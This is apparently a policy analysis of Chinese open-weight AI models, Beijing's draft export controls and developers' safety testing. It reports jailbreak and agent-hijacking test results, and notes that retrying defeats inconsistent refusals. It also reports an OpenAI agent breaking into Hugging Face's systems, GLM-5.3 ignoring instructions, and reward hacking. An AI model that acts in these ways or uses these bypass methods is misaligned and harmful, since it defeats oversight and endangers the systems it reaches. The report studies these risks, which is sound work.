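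The main difficulty would be deciding each model's tier. Kimi K3 can help a student with homework and also attempt a cyber attack, so it could fit the first tier or the second. Regulators would have to test each model before publication, but users could still make it more dangerous afterwards.

The proposal has no legal force. The roundtable took place at a court, and an official court journal published a summary, but the judges did not rule on a case or adopt Chen's tiers. Cheung and Wang say legal scholars are discussing the idea and that it is gaining support. They also say that China's *Model Law on Artificial Intelligence*, despite its official-sounding name, is a draft that researchers at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote on their own initiative.

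Officials seem to like the general idea. In late July Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the reasoning behind tiers to a general audience. In October the Commerce Ministry said its draft rules reflected "graded and classified" management. But the ministry's version is much less strict on open-source AI than Chen's.

### The export rules of October 2026

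On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export catalogue, 23 of them in AI. The ministries revise the catalogue regularly. The July 2025 changes concerned battery materials and building technology, according to the translator's note to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*.

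The catalogue lists some technologies that companies may not export at all and others that they need a licence to export. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and modify malicious code. It would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

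In a set of published answers to questions about the draft, the Commerce Ministry (2026) explained how the rules would apply to different ways of offering a model abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access to a restricted model through an API, website or app | not a technology export |
| Installs a restricted model on servers abroad | an export that needs a licence |
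| Installs it in the company's own cloud abroad | an automatic licence may be available |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | automatic licence, almost immediately |
| Shares technology that is already public | outside the controls |

If these answers describe the final rules correctly, a Chinese company would find it easier to publish a restricted model's weights than to supply the model to one foreign bank. Publication would get an automatic licence, but the company would need an ordinary licence to supply a copy that ran on the bank's own servers. Once the weights were public, the bank could download them without a licence.

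The ministry probably does not consider open weights a serious danger, given how it wrote the draft rules. It says it wants to support an open-source ecosystem, and the draft is better evidence of this than a speech would be, because officials would have to follow it when a company applied. But the draft does not require anyone to publish their weights. Selling access through an API needs no licence, so Alibaba could keep its flagship model closed.

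The draft's automatic licence presumably applies only to items on the restricted list, so a company could not avoid a ban on prohibited technology by calling its release open source. The effect on releases then depends largely on how the ministry defines each item. In British tests, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro attacked simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted-access Mythos 5. If the final catalogue listed every model that can write malicious code as prohibited technology, Moonshot could not publish Kimi K3.1 Pro's successor. The ministry probably means something narrower, since it says most items have specific technical criteria, but exporters have to judge for themselves whether an item covers their technology.

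Public consultation closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December. But one part has applied since 16 October and requires exporters to register a listed technology with the ministry before certain transfers, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. These transfers include licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, which could cover a licence that lets anyone in the world use a model, though the ministry's answers do not make this clear. To register, a company must tell officials what it plans to export, but it does not need their approval.

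The ministry could easily tighten the system by replacing the automatic licence with an ordinary one, so that officials would have to approve each release that contained restricted technology. Kotasthane and colleagues expected restrictions to begin in about late 2028. The legal means could be in place well before then, even if officials do not use them against open models.

### What the order of events rules out

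The releases since July provide a test of whether these discussions stopped anyone from publishing:

| Date in 2026 | Official step | Release |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Reuters reports the ministry's meetings | |
| 16 or 17 July | | Kimi K3 available through Moonshot |
| 17 July | Xi's speech | |
| 27 July | | Kimi K3 weights |
| 12 August | | Qwen3.8-Max weights |
| 16 October | draft catalogue; registration begins | |
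| by 22 October | | GLM-5.3 weights |
| 23 October | | Kimi K3.1 Pro available through Moonshot |
| by 5 November | | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights |
| 11 November | | Qwen4-Max, without weights |

Kimi K3's weights appeared on 27 July, which suggests that the meetings had not led to an immediate ban on publishing China's best models. Moonshot is unlikely to have defied a ban, because it was preparing to list its shares and needed regulators' goodwill. Two companies from the meetings also kept publishing. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 22 October. These releases rule out, with reasonable confidence, a general ban on open models of this level between July and early November.

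Kimi K3.1 Pro is a particularly good test because the ministry had time to object before the weights came out. Moonshot AI announced it as an open-weight model a week after registration began and released the weights up to 13 days later. DeepSeek released R1's weights with the announcement, so officials might have learned of that model too late to stop it.

Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and therefore did not consider them an unacceptable risk. This is convincing if officials had examined the models, but they may have paid little attention, as Dean Ball suspected when K3 came out. Inattention was less likely by October, because the ministry was then writing rules about AI and cyber attacks.

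The sequence does not rule out a limit for stronger models. Two of Reuters' sources said any restrictions might apply only to future models, and the threshold could lie just above K3.1 Pro. The sequence also does not rule out a private review in which officials looked at K3 and allowed it, because outsiders could not tell an approved release from one that officials had ignored.

Officials might also have let Moonshot publish on certain conditions. Webster notes that a worried government can require developers to remove dangerous material from the training data or teach a model to refuse certain requests, instead of banning open weights. According to Constantin, Moonshot announced on 23 October that it had cut hacking data. The draft rules had come out only a week earlier, which is probably too little time to change the training data and retrain a large model, so the published draft is unlikely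 to be the reason. But the ministry says it consulted major companies beforehand, and if Moonshot was one of them, it could have known about the rules in advance. Reuters does not name Moonshot among the companies at the summer meetings, and Moonshot had other reasons to make the change.

Qwen4-Max is the only release in the table that looks like the result of a new restriction. Alibaba had attended the meetings, and it withheld the weights of its flagship less than a month after the draft appeared. But Qwen4-Max was weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro on the Artificial Analysis index, and Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights days earlier. A limit based on general ability would have stopped Moonshot first. Officials may have singled out Alibaba, but the company's cloud business gave it a good reason to withhold the weights even without a restriction.

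### What could lead to an order

Webster doubts that Beijing will act against open models as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, though outsiders often expect it to. People in China have to verify their identity to get online and to use the platforms that reach large audiences, so the authorities could probably trace a dissident who used an open model to organise protests. The best models also need expensive hardware, which would be hard to operate unnoticed.

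He considers cyber attacks a more plausible trigger, especially if a Chinese model contributed to a disaster and other countries blamed China. The draft catalogue supports this view, because the ministry's main examples of AI risk are malicious code and attacks on critical infrastructure. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese officials were deeply worried that Washington would use Mythos against China. That fear is a reason to want a Chinese equivalent as well as to keep such a model secret.

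A laboratory demonstration that a model could help design a new pathogen might also alarm China's leaders. Even then, Webster thinks they might decide that better safeguards were enough.

### Instructions that nobody publishes

No public document shows officials ordering a company to publish a model or keep it closed. This is weak evidence of the companies' independence, because Chinese officials often give instructions without writing them down or publishing them. Chinese financial regulators, for example, have long used "window guidance", in which an official tells a bank what the government expects without issuing a rule. The limits on travel by AI staff also became known through the press.

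*Red Open Source* (Tomek, 2025), a master's thesis that compares DeepSeek with Alibaba's Qwen, describes China's approach to AI as a "guerrilla" style of policy. Under this approach, regulators keep the rules flexible and revise them often, which lets them encourage innovation without giving up political control. A company therefore cannot rely only on the written rules, because officials may change their minds before they revise the text.

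Companies have strong reasons to follow an informal request from officials. Moonshot needs regulators' cooperation to list its shares, DeepSeek has state-backed investors, and both need staff who can travel. An official might be able to delay a release with a phone call questioning its timing, without making any threat.

Secrecy is not perfect, however. Three people told Reuters about the ministry's meetings within about a month. If instructions about particular models were common, reporters would probably have heard of some. How much their silence matters depends on how often such instructions leak. Suppose that an analyst initially puts the chance of a secret instruction about some release at 50 percent. If 40 percent of such instructions became public, hearing nothing would lower the estimate to

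(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375,

or about 38 percent. If only 10 percent became public, it would fall to 47 percent, which is hardly a change.

The same uncertainty applies to instructions to publish. An official might have called Alibaba in the two days between Xi's speech and the company's promise to open Qwen 3.8. Or its managers might have acted on what they thought officials wanted, in which case the government influenced the release without giving an instruction that anyone could leak.

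## What developers do about severe risks before release

Outsiders can see much of what a developer does before it publishes a model, though not private instructions. A developer that was unaware of severe risks would not test for them or mention them. One that accepted the risks would test for them and publish its models whatever it found. A cautious developer would sometimes delay a model or withhold part of it.

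### Six developers compared

The table compares the main developers on five things. A safety framework is a document that sets out which abilities a developer would consider too dangerous and what it would do if a model had them. The Seoul commitments are promises that AI companies made at an international summit in 2024. "None known" means there is no well-known public record, though something may still have happened.

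| Developer | Published safety framework | Signed the Seoul commitments | Severe-risk results at launch | Outside testing before the weights came out | Model delayed or restricted for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | no | no | none known; a safety report on R1 came later | none known | none known |
| Alibaba | no | no | some on misaligned behaviour | none known | attack data removed from Qwen4-Max's training |
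| Moonshot | none known | no | none for Kimi K3 | Kimi K3, by British and US agencies | hacking data cut for Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | no | yes | hacking scores for GLM-5.3, but no safeguard results | GLM-5.3, by selected partners | GLM-5.3's weights delayed two weeks |
| MiniMax | none known | yes | none known | none known | none known |
| ByteDance | none known | no | none known | none known | none known |

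Much of the evidence here comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators. One of the experts was Zeng Yi, the Chinese scientist who wants safety to come before speed. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D- overall. DeepSeek got an F, down from a D the previous winter. All three companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and checks by outsiders.

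The index relies heavily on what companies publish, so a developer that tests its models in private gets little credit. The institute also sent each company a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute did not grade Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. It stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2 or Moonshot released Kimi K3.

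ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, which makes misuse easier to stop, but its reasons appear to be commercial. It recently took a more deliberate step by setting up a safety department, which Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026. ByteDance has not yet shown whether the department has any real power.

### Promises and frameworks

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to set limits on the severe risks they would tolerate. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Z.ai signed in May 2024, and MiniMax joined later.

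A year after the summit, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments, although it called compliance patchy around the world. Z.ai still had no published framework when the Future of Life Institute checked in mid-2026. Z.ai must have known that severe risks were a concern, because it had signed a document about them, but it did not treat the promise as urgent.

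Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made a separate set of safety commitments in December 2024 through an industry body linked to CAICT, a government research institute. Companies renewed the commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was absent. A company can miss a signing for many reasons, so this is only weak evidence that DeepSeek had lost interest.

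The companies that build the strongest models could adopt a risk framework and tests that already exist in China. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 and has been testing models against it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at the laboratory updated the tests in February to cover AI agents more thoroughly. The updated tests assess five kinds of risk, including cyber attacks and the manipulation of people.

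### What independent safeguard tests found

A language model's safeguards include training to refuse harmful requests and any separate programs that screen what users ask. Testers make harmful requests directly and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into answering.

Early results for Chinese models were poor. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's model was also 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions that testers had planted to divert an AI agent from its task.

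Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did much better nine months later. CAISI gave it 30 requests for help with cyber attacks, each clearly stating a malicious purpose, and it refused most of them. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and chose the most effective, but GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it.

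GLM-5.2 did not refuse at all when the harmful purpose was less obvious. It attempted all ten tasks that CAISI gave it from ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome. Ten tasks is a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still attempt all ten about 6 percent of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06). But even refusing a quarter of them would be a weak safeguard.

Developers aren't necessarily careless if their models do such tasks, because security staff also build attacks to prove that a flaw is real. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American models had blocked its requests. A developer could reasonably decide that its model should refuse only people who state bad intentions, but the model would then also help any criminal who didn't reveal the purpose of a request.

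GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones. CAISI measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but did not check whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how much danger GLM-5.2 added.

AISI, the British institute, reports that safeguards barely interfered with its own tests of recent open models. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused, mostly when AISI asked it to work out how a program functioned without its source code. The testers simply asked again. If a model refuses a request with probability r each time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

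1 − rⁿ.

A model that refuses 80 percent of the time has a 67 percent chance of complying at least once in five attempts, and an 89 percent chance in ten. Inconsistent refusals therefore do little to stop a patient attacker, especially one who runs the model privately and cannot be banned.

These comparisons are somewhat unfair to Chinese developers. CAISI tested the American models with all the safeguards in their public versions, including separate screening programs. But it downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use in its service. This is still the right test for someone worried about misuse, because an attacker can also download the model and run it without those filters.

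Safeguards against misuse are also weak evidence that a developer has addressed loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia AI, which runs a platform that monitors the risks of leading models, announced that misuse safeguards were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular. Ignoring an instruction in a test is much less serious than escaping human control, but developers would want to know about it before letting a model work unsupervised.

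Concordia AI's newsletter covered how DeepSeek limits a related problem in agents, reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing the task. This work is weak evidence of concern about catastrophe, because developers also have a commercial reason to fix the problem, since customers don't want an agent that cheats.

### The warning about Kimi K3

Kimi K3 comes closest to being a case where a developer knew of a bad test result and published the model anyway. The British and American agencies UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 after Moonshot opened paid access but before it published the weights. On 23 July 2026 they reported that K3's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting to build attacks or carry out offensive cyber operations. They also concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if told to and given initial access.

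Moonshot published the weights four days later, on schedule. Someone at the company had very likely read the report by then, since it was about Moonshot's most important product.

This is consistent with Moonshot knowing about the risk and accepting it, but also with Moonshot having good reason to think the risk was small. K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models, and four closed models that anyone could pay to use had already completed the same simulated attack. The test network was also deliberately built with a route for the attacker, so success there did not mean that K3 could break into a well-run company. Moonshot could have concluded that publishing K3 would change little.

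With only four days to react, Moonshot could not have retrained such a large model, though it could have broken its public promise and postponed releasing the weights. A company that wanted outside tests to influence its decision would arrange them before announcing a release date.

Three months later, Moonshot announced a cut in hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The cut may have been a response to the criticism of K3.

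### Z.ai's two-week delay

The strongest evidence of caution is Z.ai's decision to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. When Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to finish security checks and strengthen the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported the decision for Reuters. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously cited safety publicly as a reason for delaying open weights.

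In the meantime, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. The plan resembled Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to organisations that defend important software.

Z.ai's actions suggest that it was aware of the risk. It measured a dangerous ability, told the public about it and changed a release date because of it. In *GLM-5.3* (2026), the page that accompanies the weights, Z.ai wrote that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

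Z.ai had partly caused the surprise. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws by letting it practise. Z.ai may have expected the model to find flaws well but been surprised by how well it could exploit them. On ExploitBench, the score for writing attacks rose from 24.4 percent for GLM-5.2 to 54.4 percent for GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, which tests how well models find known flaws, the score rose only from 77.2 to 84.5 percent.

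The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Moonshot had waited 10 or 11 days between announcing K3 and publishing its weights, for ordinary technical reasons, so the safety checks may have added only a few days to Z.ai's release. Z.ai also announced an approximate release date in advance, which suggests that it expected to publish regardless of what the checks found.

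The delay was also good publicity. A company that calls its model almost too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable it is, and Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 directly with Mythos 5. It said that open release helps defenders and that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. But if Z.ai had wanted only publicity, it could have announced the scores and published the weights on the same day.

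Z.ai applied the delay only to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai published the weights of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which people had already used when it was offered anonymously as Ox Alpha. According to Park's dates, this was three days before the delay ended. Flash has 320 billion parameters and GLM-5.3 has 753 billion, so Flash may be much worse at hacking, but a cautious company would explain why Flash needed no delay.

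Other developers did not follow Z.ai's example that month. DeepSeek released the final V4-Pro the day before Z.ai announced its delay. In Z.ai's comparison, V4-Pro scored 83.3 percent on CyberGym, almost as high as GLM-5.3's score. Finding flaws is less dangerous than exploiting them, so DeepSeek may have had less to worry about. But the two companies made different decisions in the same week about models that performed similarly on an important test, which is evidence that concern about severe risks varies between Chinese developers.

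### Whether the delay made GLM-5.3 safer

Z.ai has not published results that show what the two weeks achieved. Its page for GLM-5.3 lists three sets of hacking scores but no safeguard results, and Z.ai didn't publish safeguard results for GLM-5.2 either.

Outside tests suggest that the safeguards remained weak. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026) used simple techniques to get past them 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells closed models, so they had an interest in this result. But it agrees with what the British and American governments found for GLM-5.2 and K3.

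GLM-5.3 had weak safeguards, and in Irregular's tests it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

Z.ai can limit its model's most sensitive functions to verified users on its own service, but even with better testing, it could not impose that limit on people who download the weights. When it announced GLM-5.3, Z.ai acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified or used the published model. The company therefore knew that its restrictions would largely stop working after two weeks, and it published the model anyway. This is the clearest example among the developers' decisions of knowingly accepting a risk, though Z.ai argued that defenders would gain more than attackers.

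Cornelißen says the model needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory to run and considers that a brutal requirement, but rented servers can meet it. Hugging Face counted about 410,000 downloads of GLM-5.3 in one month. Many of these will be automatic or repeat downloads, but even a small fraction of the total would be too many copies to track down.

### What American developers did with similar models

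The fair comparison for GLM-5.2's release is with how developers handled American models of about the same ability, not with how Anthropic handled Mythos, which is far better at hacking. The table uses ExploitBench scores, which come from CAISI except where marked.

| Model | ExploitBench score | How the developer released it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 57% | closed, for selected organisations |
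| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | 54% (Z.ai's figure) | selected partners, then open weights after two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 41% | closed, for the public, with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | closed, for the public, with safeguards |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 32% (joint UK and US test) | paying users, then open weights after 10 or 11 days |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 21% | subscribers, then open weights within four days |

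OpenAI and Anthropic sold the public models that were better at writing attacks than K3 or GLM-5.2. Anthropic also sold Claude Opus 4.6, whose overall hacking ability was similar to GLM-5.2's. An American developer would therefore probably have released a model like GLM-5.2 too, but kept the weights private, screened requests and banned customers who misused the model. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 was more likely than Opus 4.6 to answer biology questions, even though the two models had similar hacking ability.

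GLM-5.3, by contrast, scored close to Mythos Preview. The true gap may be somewhat larger than the table shows, because the two scores come from different testers and Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was three points higher than CAISI's. Anthropic decided that a model at this level should go only to trusted defenders, whereas Z.ai limited GLM-5.3 to partners for two weeks and then released it to everyone.

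Z.ai could reply with the follower's argument that defenders had had time to prepare, in this case about four and a half months. Fasano and colleagues say that Glasswing's members used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software before attackers had anything similar. If defenders had repaired most of those flaws by August, GLM-5.3 was less dangerous than an identical open model would have been in April. But a flaw that has been found still has to be repaired, and many organisations install repairs late or not at all.

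Western companies also vary in how careful they are. In the AI Safety Index, xAI and the French company Mistral got the same overall F as DeepSeek, while Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of both. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. Meta and all three Chinese companies failed on existential safety (preparation for risks such as loss of human control), where no company did better than a D+. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits.

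The largest difference is in risk assessment, where Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C+ and the Chinese developers got an F. The leading American companies publish much more than the Chinese ones about what their models can do wrong, but they have not shown that they would stop a release because of those risks.

### Why Chinese developers publish so few tests

Developers that sign commitments, remove dangerous data or measure hacking skills probably know about severe risks, so they may have reasons other than ignorance for testing little or publishing few results.

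Cost only partly explains the gaps in developers' testing for severe risks. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ten attempts would cost about $460 and $12, while Kotasthane and colleagues put the cost of training a frontier open model at about $200 million. A full testing programme costs much more, because building realistic test networks requires experts and biology studies with human volunteers take months. But basic safeguard tests are cheap. CAISI's cyber test used 30 requests and 30 jailbreaks, or at most 900 combinations. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 on 1,507 CyberGym tasks to measure how well it could find flaws, so it could also have afforded to test how often the model refused harmful requests.

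Delay is the more serious drawback of testing. A company that finds a problem has to either delay the release to fix it or publish a model with a known fault, which gives developers an incentive not to test too thoroughly.

Weak legal pressure is a better explanation. The Future of Life Institute thinks the Chinese companies' ratings mostly reflect Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative, and its reviewers described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". American companies also respond to law. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. If a legal duty can lead even xAI, which failed overall, to produce a framework, it could probably lead DeepSeek to do the same.

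Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, predicts that hackers will use open Chinese models in ways that embarrass the Communist Party, and that stricter regulation will follow. But according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report by a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI but gave it medium-to-low priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. A developer guided by such reports would focus on other risks.

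Companies may also test more than they publish. CAICT runs a safety benchmark for Chinese models, and Chinese companies can register for its assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that a state-backed testing institution greatly expanded its benchmark in early 2026 to include frontier risks.

The public sees only part of the results. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that the benchmark covered topics such as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but that a May 2025 update gave results only for hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. In the hallucination tests described in CAICT's later report, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10 percent of the time. If CAICT tested the same models for power-seeking, it may have shared the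 results privately with their developers.

Developers that tested their models without publishing the results would be better informed, but they wouldn't necessarily look more responsible. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority also tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against misuse for cyber attacks. If developers received results like these in private and changed nothing, they were accepting the risk. Without access to the results, hospitals and other possible victims can't judge what to prepare for.

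The remaining explanation is that open release makes many safeguards pointless. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights may see little reason to spend months training it to refuse dangerous requests when someone will remove those refusals within days.

This is a good reason to spend less on refusals, but it makes tests of dangerous abilities more important. If safeguards won't last, the developer has to assume that attackers will be able to use all of the model's abilities, and the decision to publish is its last chance to prevent that. The developer can also remove dangerous material before training, as Moonshot and Alibaba say they did. A user can't restore that knowledge by switching off a filter, though someone with enough data and computing power could restore it by training the model further.

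To test whether removing hacking data works, a developer would have to train two versions of a model, one with the data and one without, and publish both sets of scores. Moonshot published no such comparison for K3.1 Pro, so outsiders can't tell how much removing the data reduced the model's hacking ability. The surest protection is to keep a dangerous model's weights private, but none of the six developers has publicly said that it permanently withheld a flagship model's weights because of a safety test.
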